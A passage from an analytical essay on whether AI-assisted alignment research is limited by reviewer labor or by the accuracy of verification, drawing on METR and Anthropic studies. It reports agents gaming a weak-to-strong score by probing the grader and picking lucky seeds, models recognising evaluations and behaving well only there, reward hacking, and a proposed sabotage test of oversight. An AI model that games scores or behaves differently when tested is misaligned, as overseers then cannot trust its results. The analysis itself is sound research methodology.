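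Their own program also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%). But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a failed check is a reason for a person to look but doesn't prove an error.

A patient reader with the files could find most of the errors in these audits, which suggests a shortage of review capacity. But the audits mostly compare a paper with its own records, so they are likely to find mainly errors of this kind. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes a similar audit that recomputes scores, looks for broken rules, verifies references and compares the described method with the code. A paper could pass all four checks and still draw the wrong conclusion from an honest experiment.

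### Seeded-error tests

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. A seeded-error test avoids this problem by planting a known number of errors.

1. Collect research outputs that experts have already checked thoroughly, and keep some of them unchanged to measure false alarms.
2. Plant one flaw in each of the others. Include several kinds, such as a coding bug, a number from the wrong run, a circular measurement and a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.
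3. Assign the outputs to reviewers at random, and vary both the hours they get and whether they have AI help. Don't tell them how many flaws to expect.
4. Count a flaw as found only if the reviewer identifies it. A vague complaint about the paper doesn't count.
5. For each kind of flaw, plot the share found against the hours spent.

If reviewers keep finding a larger share of the flaws as they spend more hours, that points to a labor shortage, whereas a share that levels off well below 100% points to a verification limit.

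The earlier model of review accuracy can produce both shapes if hours of review take the place of extra reviewers. With *s* again the share of flaws that nobody can see, and *p* now the chance per hour of finding any other flaw, the share found after *h* hours is

(1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*)

In the invented example below, reviewers can't see 5% of the coding flaws and have a 40% chance per hour of finding each of the others. They can't see 60% of the reasoning flaws but find the visible ones faster, with a 60% chance per hour. In the last two columns, AI help either doubles the reviewers' speed or halves the share of reasoning flaws they can't see.

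| Hours per output | Coding flaws found | Reasoning flaws found | Reasoning flaws, faster review | Reasoning flaws, fewer blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 42% |
| 2 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 59% |
| 4 | 83% | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| 8 | 93% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The eight-hour results show that hiring more reviewers would work for coding flaws but not for reasoning flaws. A company that saw only the one-hour results, when reviewers are still missing most flaws of both kinds, might hire more reviewers for both. The eight-hour results also show that AI that speeds up review gets reviewers to the 40% ceiling sooner, while AI that helps with blind spots raises the ceiling to 70%.

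With 100 planted flaws at each point on the curve, a measured change from 39% to 40% would be compatible with a true increase of up to about 15 percentage points. A curve can also flatten because reviewers get tired or lack the right expertise, so the organizers should try fresh reviewers and the best available specialists before concluding that they have found a verification limit. If the specialists find the remaining flaws, the shortage is of skilled labor.

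In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) ran experiments close to this design, with repeated readings by AI models in place of human hours. The main experiment used naturally occurring bugs instead of planted ones. An AI model wrote short programs, and hidden tests identified 110 that were defective and 150 that were correct. A model from another company then read each program up to eight times without seeing the tests.

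One reading by the model caught 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings caught 30.0%. The gains were shrinking, but the eighth reading still added about 2 percentage points. More readings also produced more false alarms, and after eight the model had objected to 16% of the correct programs. Combining twenty readings from three groups of models caught 48% of the defects but flagged 36% of the correct programs. A detection curve can keep rising simply because reviewers object to more things, so it should be reported with a false-alarm curve.

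Fifty-seven of the defective programs went undetected in all twenty of those readings. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do, so a careful reader might have had no way to tell that the program would fail the hidden test. Research reviewers would face a similar problem if they were asked whether a model is "deceptive" without agreeing on a definition, and more reading time wouldn't help them much, though a clearer question might.

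In a smaller comparison of 56 defective programs, telling the model to look for behavior that the visible tests didn't cover raised the number it flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25. A ceiling measured under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

Dong also planted faults in scientific datasets. A program that compared the data with its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and the AI reader flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, or 80%, because they often caught different faults. Adding a different kind of check can therefore catch faults that repeating the same check would miss. Dong also found that some supposedly clean items had real defects, which made the AI reader's false-alarm rate look higher than it was.

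These experiments had a single author and no human reviewers, so they can't show where the curve for human experts flattens. Chan and colleagues propose a related test in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in an isolated environment, then records how often the company's normal oversight catches the sabotage. An AI system trying to hide a flaw might put it where a human experimenter would not think to. Chan and colleagues rate the test's feasibility as low to moderate, since the environment has to resemble the company's real workflow.

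### Defect retrospectives

Seeded-error tests measure how reviewers handle artificial flaws. Companies can also study real flaws after the fact by comparing defect rates across levels of review, as Chan and colleagues suggest in their Metric 9, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives".

If heavily reviewed outputs have far fewer errors found later than similar outputs with little review, more reviewing would probably help, which supports the labor shortage explanation. If both groups have about the same number, review isn't catching these errors.

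Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as low to moderate, depending on the type of output, and expect it to take more effort than any of their other oversight metrics. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. Many outputs also mix human and AI work, so the company would need to label who wrote what. Companies that define a defect or a review differently could not compare their results. Companies may also be reluctant to publish figures that make their oversight look poor.

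The delay can create a false trend. Suppose 20 of every 100 outputs contain a serious flaw, and 5 of these flaws are found within three months, 10 within six months and 15 within a year. In a count at the end of the year, outputs from January would have a defect rate of about 15% and outputs from September about 5%. The defect rate would seem to have fallen by two-thirds, although the true rate stayed at 20%. To avoid this, the company should compare outputs at the same age, such as six months after completion, which means waiting six months to measure each new group of outputs.

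Anthropic could test its automated code reviewer on past changes because incidents on claude.ai had already exposed the bugs. Alignment research has fewer such incidents to learn from.

### Errors that author and checker share

Every count in this section leaves out errors that nobody recognized. If the agent that wrote a paper and everyone who checked it share a mistaken assumption, the paper is recorded as sound.

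Statisticians often estimate how many errors remain from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. If each finds 30 errors and 18 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. The method assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose there are really 100 errors, 50 of which neither reviewer can detect. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any of the other 50, they would each find about 30, with about 18 in common. The estimate would again be about 50, and nothing in the data would reveal the 50 undetectable errors.

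Repeated checks by the same AI model are far from independent. If each of Dong's readings had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight readings would have caught about 60% of the defects. They caught half that because the model tended to catch the same defects each time.

Using a checker from another company might help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. In one of Dong's tests on scientific code, a model from another company caught 73% of the defective programs, while the model that had written them caught 26%. The outside model also flagged twice as many correct programs (36% compared with 18%), so it may simply flag programs more readily.

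Mechanical checks can also miss an error that is repeated consistently across files. Dong tested a program that traces each number in a report to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own files but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong result. An AI reader flagged 23 of those 25. Rerunning the code could also expose such a fabrication, but not a mistake in the experiment's design.

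Bowkis and colleagues describe a design flaw that people might not think to look for. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test written by an AI system could reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested, even if the wording looks normal to a person. The model might then behave well because it has recognized the test. A rerun would give the same reassuring result, and so might a reimplementation if another AI system wrote it.

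Organizers of seeded-error tests can reduce this problem by planting errors that expert reviewers missed and that surfaced years later. Outsiders with different training could design other errors, which the organizers could keep secret from the reviewers and the developers of the AI checkers. Even then, the test could include only the kinds of error that someone has recognized.

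## Speedup on auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks

If checking is what limits research, AI should save the most time on tasks that a program can grade. The speedup gap measures this difference. It is the speedup on auto-graded tasks (*S*ₐ) divided by the speedup on judgment-graded tasks (*S*ⱼ) that take equally skilled people the same time without AI:

*G* = *S*ₐ / *S*ⱼ

Suppose two tasks each take a researcher 12 hours without AI. With AI, the auto-graded task takes 1.2 hours and the judgment-graded task takes 6. The speedups are 10 and 2, so the gap, expressed as a ratio, is 5. Since both tasks take 12 hours without AI, dividing 6 by 1.2 gives the same answer.

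Auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks should be matched by length because AI systems tend to do better on short tasks. Comparing one-hour coding problems with month-long investigations would produce a gap in speedup even if grading made no difference. The hours counted for each task should include instructing the agent, checking its work and repairing it. Time spent waiting for a free reviewer should be recorded separately, since it reflects review capacity.

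To average the speedup over several tasks, an analyst should divide the total hours without AI by the total hours with AI. Suppose AI cuts one 10-hour task to 6 minutes and saves no time on another 10-hour task. The individual speedups are 100 and 1, which average about 50, but the total time falls only from 20 hours to 10.1, a speedup of about 2.

### Four cells instead of two fields

Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, and they recommend that companies compare how far AI has automated each. Since the two fields contain different mixes of tasks, a fair test also separates auto-graded from judgment-graded tasks within each field, which gives four groups to compare.

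| | Auto-graded | Judgment-graded |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make training code run faster while it still passes fixed tests | Decide whether a small experiment justifies a large training run |
| Alignment | Lower a model's rate of false answers on a fixed benchmark | Decide whether a set of tests shows that a model isn't scheming |

If verification is the limit, there should be a gap between the auto-graded and judgment-graded columns in both rows, because capabilities researchers also have to make judgments that no program can score. If labor is scarce, the columns should differ little, because agents add labor to both kinds of task. Hours should then fall by about the same factor on each, as long as the agents are competent at both.

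If alignment work speeds up less than capabilities work on both auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks, the alignment team probably lacks tools or investment, since difficult grading can't explain a smaller speedup on auto-graded tasks. If it speeds up less only on judgment-graded tasks, that would suggest that alignment judgments are unusually hard, which is Carlsmith's worry about conceptual research.

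Suppose AI speeds up auto-graded tasks by a factor of 10 and judgment-graded tasks by a factor of 2, in both fields. If auto-graded tasks took up a share *a* of a field's hours before AI, the field's overall speedup is

*S* = 1 / (*a*/*S*ₐ + (1 − *a*)/*S*ⱼ)

Suppose auto-graded tasks take up 80% of the hours in capabilities work and 30% in alignment work, and that auto-graded tasks become 10 times faster while judgment-graded tasks become 2 times faster. Out of every 100 hours of capabilities work, the 80 auto-graded hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 shrink to 10, leaving 18 hours, an overall speedup of 5.6. In alignment, 30 hours shrink to 3 and 70 shrink to 35, leaving 38 hours, a speedup of 2.6. An ordinary weighted average of the speedups would give 8.4 and 4.4, which is too high because, as in Amdahl's law, the tasks that speed up less take up most of the remaining time.

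Capabilities research gains more than twice as much as alignment research here, although AI helps both fields equally on each kind of task. A manager who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the alignment team needs better software. That could be right in a different company, because very different cells can produce the same totals.

| Speedups | Capabilities, auto-graded | Capabilities, judgment-graded | Alignment, auto-graded | Alignment, judgment-graded | Capabilities overall | Alignment overall |
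|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading makes the difference | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Tools or investment make the difference | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The formula requires the shares of hours from before AI. With AI, auto-graded tasks take up only 3 of the alignment team's 38 hours, or 8%. An analyst who used that share would put the team's overall speedup at 2.1 instead of 2.6.

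### Anthropic's three results

Public results cover parts of this table, but most measure quality or success rates instead of hours saved. The clearest auto-graded result comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model release. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

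These multiples describe the code and don't show how much time a researcher saves. Anthropic could estimate that by timing how long someone working with Claude takes to reach the fourfold improvement. If it took half an hour, including checking, the speedup would be between 8 and 16 times. Anthropic also cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into faster training of real models. It considers comparisons between models, or between a model and a person, more informative. Those comparisons still show a very large gain within a year on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

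Anthropic's second result tests how well models judge what to try next. Anthropic used 129 real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it picked a moment when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The choice made by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was judged better 64% of the time.

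Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. A second researcher might also have beaten the first more than half the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% win rates applied to research in general, the model would beat the researcher half the time only if about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions had room for improvement. However, a suggestion that lost to a strong move may have been nearly as good.

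The third result is the success rate in coding sessions, which Anthropic sorts into four levels of difficulty. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate as judged by Claude reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic gives the example of a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude isolated the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days, so assuming eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster, not counting any time the engineer spent checking.

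However, an open-ended task doesn't always need judgment to grade. The engineer didn't know what was causing the crashes, but anyone could see whether they had stopped. Deciding whether a model is safe to release may start from a much clearer question, yet offer no such way to confirm the answer. Some of the rise to 76% may therefore come from tasks that should count as auto-graded.

Most other evidence of acceleration at Anthropic also comes from auto-graded tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the underlying index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Before publication, Anthropic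 removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### Passing the tests and being worth merging

METR has twice compared automatic grades with human judgments of the same code, so differences between tasks can't explain any gap between the two.

In the first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to 4 hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, each for a different issue, and found none that a project could merge without more work.

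Four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the automatic grade alone would have counted them as finished. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. That is a third of the 1.3 hours the average issue had taken, so if the four were of typical length, the speedup would be at most about 3. It would be lower in practice because the estimate leaves out the time to instruct the agent and find the problems.

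In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects covered by SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code, so they were better placed to review changes than the earlier reviewers. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

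METR used that 68% as its baseline, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

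METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with 50% success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded the work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

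The agents had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR asked them how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Estimating a speedup requires both figures, but the main results don't use them.

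Passing the tests was a poor guide to quality, but maintainers who read the code could often say what was wrong with it, which matters for distinguishing labor scarcity from verification limits. This resembles the failed research projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, where the problem was mainly in production. The 68% baseline is more worrying because the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. Many of those rejections were close calls, though. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

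Automatic grades can also be too harsh. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source projects can reject good solutions because the tests were written to validate one particular change. METR looked for this problem in 27 issues and found it in one.

Research judgments have no test suite, so evaluators must rely on experts alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations, some of which address such judgments. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Some other capabilities kept improving exponentially. The evaluation-design result is close to the judgment-graded column of the table, but a fair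 comparison would also require knowing how many human proposals METR's staff would find useful.

### Training on grades and checking with them

Developers can use an automatic grader to train the model, and users can later run it to check the model's work. Both uses speed up auto-graded tasks, but they have different implications for what limits research.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Models may therefore be worse at judgment-graded tasks even if the user can easily evaluate the results.

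Users also save time on auto-graded tasks because running a test suite is faster than reading the code. This part of the speedup gap would remain even if the model were equally good at auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks.

An experiment could separate the two effects by hiding the test results from some users. Their agent could still run the tests but wouldn't report the outcome, so they would have to read the code. At the end, the experimenters would run the tests and make everyone fix any failures, so that quality stays equal. Suppose an auto-graded task takes 1.2 hours with AI when users can run the tests and 3 hours when the results are hidden, while a matched judgment-graded task takes 6 hours.

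Withholding the tests makes the auto-graded task take 2.5 times as long, and the judgment-graded task takes twice as long as that, so the total gap is a factor of 5. The factor of 2.5 comes from quicker checking when the tests are available. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the other differences between the tasks, and would mostly reflect training if the tasks are otherwise well matched.

A gap caused by training is compatible with a shortage of labor. If experts can judge the work accurately but slowly, a developer can pay them to grade thousands of examples and train the next model on their verdicts. Progress would then depend on how many expert hours the developer can buy. If the experts' verdicts are often wrong, training on more of them would teach the model to make the errors that the experts miss, which would be a verification limit in the strict sense. Measuring the gap before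 and after this training would help distinguish these cases only if experts who hadn't supplied the grades assessed the results.

### Selection, reward hacking and AI judges

The choice of tasks can create a gap between auto-graded and judgment-graded results. For its first study, METR had to pick issues whose original authors had written many tests, and it acknowledges that these issues may have been more clearly defined than most. Auto-graded tasks tend to come with precise instructions. If the judgment-graded tasks have vague ones, agents may do poorly on them because they don't know what the user wants. Giving both kinds of task equally detailed instructions would reduce this problem.

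Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. He compares benchmark-based forecasts with company data on real work. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, and about 9 minutes inside Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

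Only part of that discrepancy can come from grading. Benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave discrepancies of about 3 and 4. Besides any effect of grading, these would include the effects of messy company software and of requests that depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have.

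Who agrees to take part also affects the measured speedup. METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% in early 2025, and it began a larger experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many developers declined to join a study that would require them to work without AI. If these are the developers AI helps most, the measured speedup will be too low. If they refuse mainly because they don't want to do auto-graded work by hand, the measured gap in speedup between auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks will also be too small. It was also hard to record how long each task took when developers ran several agents at once.

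A newer study design lets every participant use AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Because this compares a newer model with an older one, it can't measure the total speedup from AI. Adding a judgment-graded task of similar length would show whether the newer model's advantage differs between auto-graded and judgment-graded work.

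Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In its first study, METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original developer's solution online. Undetected hacks inflate the auto-graded speedup. Suppose AI cuts a 12-hour task to 1.2 hours, but one result in ten is a hack that a person must later replace by hand. Including that work, the average time rises to 2.4 hours, and the speedup falls from 10 to 5. If the judgment-graded speedup is 2, the ratio between the two speedups falls from 5 to 2.5.

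Scores on auto-graded alignment tasks can also mislead because models may recognize the test. In a research note published by METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment evaluations from capability evaluations, often because the environment looks fake. An agent could therefore appear to have fixed a failure quickly because the model recognized the benchmark and behaved well on it, even though its behavior in real use had not changed. People still have to judge whether a better score reflects a real fix.

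AI judges make auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks harder to tell apart, because they make it easy to score almost anything. Anthropic used Claude to judge both the next-step comparison and the coding sessions. A judge from the same family as the models it assesses might be biased toward their way of working. The 127 moments with strong human decisions are partial evidence against this, since a judge that simply favored AI suggestions would not have rejected about 80% of them. A milder bias could still have raised the 64% figure. Having people grade a random sample of both sets would help estimate the size of any bias.

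Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's newer evaluations, which gives some reason for caution about AI judges in conceptual work. If AI judges are least reliable on the questions people find hardest to settle, using them will most understate the speedup gap between auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks on the questions where that gap may be largest.

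Human reviewers can hide the gap in the same way. Suppose a judgment-graded task takes 12 hours without AI and 2 hours with it, because the reviewer approves the result after a quick read. The measured speedup is 6, and an auto-graded speedup of 10 is only 1.7 times as large. If a third of the approved results later need 6 hours of repairs each, the average time with AI is 4 hours. The speedup falls to 3, and the gap grows to a factor of 3.3. Flaws that nobody finds are left out of the calculation, so less accurate reviewers can make the measured gap smaller.

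A large gap between the speedups on auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks doesn't establish a strict verification limit, because judgment-graded tasks may only be slow to check. A seeded-error test on the same tasks would help show whether the limit is review capacity or review accuracy.

### Whether the gap is closing

Some researchers may object that any gap is temporary. METR saw agents make decent partial progress on documentation and code quality in 2025, and suggested that these softer skills could be improving as fast as the ability to pass tests but had started from a lower level. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. It also suggests that AI systems may acquire research taste after lacking it for a while, as they did with explaining jokes.

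The measured trends are too noisy to settle this. In METR's follow-up, the share of changes that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the merge rate appeared to rise faster than the pass rate. Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. But researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would lower their success rate despite the improvement.

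Whether a gap is closing also depends on how it is expressed. METR's two time horizons for Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ by a factor of about 7, or 2.8 doublings. Time horizons on METR's main set of tasks have recently doubled about every four months. If both horizons doubled at that pace, the ratio would stay the same, but maintainers would start accepting models' work on tasks of a given length about 11 months after models first passed the tests for them. How much that delay matters to an alignment team depends on what the more capable models can do in the meantime.

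Percentages can understate progress on auto-graded tasks. Once a model passes nearly all the tests in a benchmark, its pass rate has little room to rise, so further improvement in the merge rate narrows the gap between the two rates. Harder auto-graded tasks might show that the model was still improving faster on that kind of task.

Developers can also narrow the gap by turning judgments into detailed scoring rules. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that uses maintainer-designed rubrics to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer at the June launch, scored 13.4% on the hardest set of tasks and 34.3% and 51.8% on the two broader sets. Developers could train models against such rubrics, and some of what maintainers now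 judge by reading would then be auto-graded.

Using a rubric to auto-grade tasks that previously needed judgment would be real progress on verification if maintainers agreed with the rubric's verdicts. It would also change which tasks remain in the judgment-graded column. Suppose AI speeds up half of those tasks by a factor of 4 and the other half by a factor of 1.5, and the first half then becomes auto-graded. The average speedup (harmonic mean) in the judgment-graded column would drop from 2.2 to 1.5, and the gap between the columns would appear to widen although no task had become slower. An evaluator tracking the gap over several years should keep each task in its original column.

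## What happens to output when labor is added

The most direct test of the two explanations is to add researchers or agents to a field and measure how much its validated output rises. The rise should be large if labor is scarce and small if verification is what limits output.

### Measuring the response

The labor response compares the two changes on a logarithmic scale:

*R* = log(output after / output before) / log(labor after / labor before)

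A response (*R*) of 1 means that validated output grew in proportion to labor, and 0 means that it didn't grow. If a team doubles its labor and its validated output rises 90%, *R* is log 1.9 / log 2, or 0.93, which supports labor scarcity. If output rises only 10%, *R* is 0.14, which is consistent with verification limits. The logarithms make labor increases of different sizes comparable, so a team that triples its labor and gets 17% more output also has a response of 0.14.

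The added labor has to include reviewers as well as producers, because otherwise a low response may only reflect a shortage of review capacity. Computing *R* separately for claims also helps. If there are enough reviewers, a response of 0.93 for claims and 0.14 for validated output would be hard to explain without some limit on accuracy.

Small teams can't measure this well. Suppose validated results rise from 20 a year to 22 after labor doubles. If such counts vary by chance in the usual way, the 95% interval around the response of 0.14 runs from about −0.7 to 1.0, which is consistent with both explanations. With a rise from 200 to 220, the interval is about −0.1 to 0.4, which rules out a response of 0.93. The company should also choose at random which teams get the extra labor, because managers tend to send people to projects that are going well, which would have produced more anyway.

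### Why compute has to stay fixed

Economists often describe production with the Cobb-Douglas function, in which output depends on labor *L* and another input, here compute *K*:

*Y* = *L*^*β* × *K*^(1 − *β*)

METR (2026) uses the same function in a note on AI uplift for Anthropic's researchers, with code and non-code work as the two inputs. If *β* is 0.5, doubling labor alone multiplies output by 1.41, a response of 0.5. Doubling both labor and compute doubles output. An observer who overlooked the added compute would attribute the whole increase to labor and report a response of 1.

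The function also shows that a middling response is no evidence of a verification limit. In this example, the response would be 0.5 even if every result were trivial to check, because twice as many people are sharing the same machines.

Varying labor and compute separately avoids this problem. The table shows hypothetical figures for a field that starts with 200 validated results a year. "Labor" includes reviewers.

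| What limits the field | Twice the labor | Twice the compute | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 380 | 220 | 400 |
| Compute | 220 | 380 | 400 |
| Accuracy of checking | 220 | 220 | 230 |

Doubling labor alone can't tell the last two rows apart.

With AI agents, the line between labor and compute is blurry because agents run on the same kind of chips as the experiments. A reasonable rule is to count the chips that run the agents as labor and the chips that run their experiments as compute, and to cap only the compute. Companies would have to enforce that cap, because researchers find uses for idle machines. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline.

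### Nine agents and one score

The best-known case of adding AI labor to an alignment problem is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026. It addresses weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model stands in for humans who will one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves.

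They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.5 if the weak teacher scores 60%, the strong student scores 70% after learning from the teacher, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a task of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same task for a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each had its own workspace, and they shared code and findings on a forum. They proposed ideas, ran the experiments and reached a PGR of 0.97.

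If both people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours. The agents put in about 7 times as many and got a score about 4 times as high, so the formula gives a response of 0.73. That figure means very little. The score can't go above 1, so it would have to flatten eventually. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Nobody held compute fixed. And the PGR measures how good the best method was, not how many results survived an independent check.

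A comparison within the study is more informative about labor. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and the team reached more than four times the human score. Nine agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When agents try the same thing, counting them overstates how much labor a company has added. A small increase in output may therefore only mean that the new workers duplicated the old ones' work.

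### How each side can claim the result

Wen and colleagues present the study as evidence of a labor shortage. They write that Anthropic has many more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so handing well-specified problems to agents frees researchers for vaguer ones. The agents also succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than coming up with them would have.

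Anthropic notes that humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. It picked this problem because a single number measures success, which is unusual in alignment research, and a program graded every attempt. Agents should do well under those conditions whether the bottleneck is labor or verification, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 does little to distinguish the two explanations.

The agents found ways to game even this score. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Some changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose. Others tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. On a math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the teacher altogether. None of the researchers had predicted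 these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but Wen and colleagues concede that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a tuning set.

Results outside the original task were mixed.

| Where the method was tried | Agents' best method | A second method |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | PGR 0.94 | PGR 0.75 |
| Coding problems | PGR 0.47 | Worse than no improvement |

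The 0.47 on coding was still about double the best human-tuned result. In the harder trial, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the best method may not have been tested on the production system.

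A defender of the labor view can reasonably say that one attempt with one idea proves little. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the larger model knew because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two answers, and more labor might fix that. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. Shortcuts in the math and coding data even carried over to the harder test questions meant to catch them.

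A curve showing how well methods transfer as agent hours increase would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't provide one. If transfer keeps improving along with the score, labor is producing validated results, but if the score climbs while transfer stays flat, the extra hours are going into fitting the test. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit.

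### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A larger study in August 2026 comes closer to providing that curve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the full account of Anthropic's work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained small open models to try to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip.

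Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

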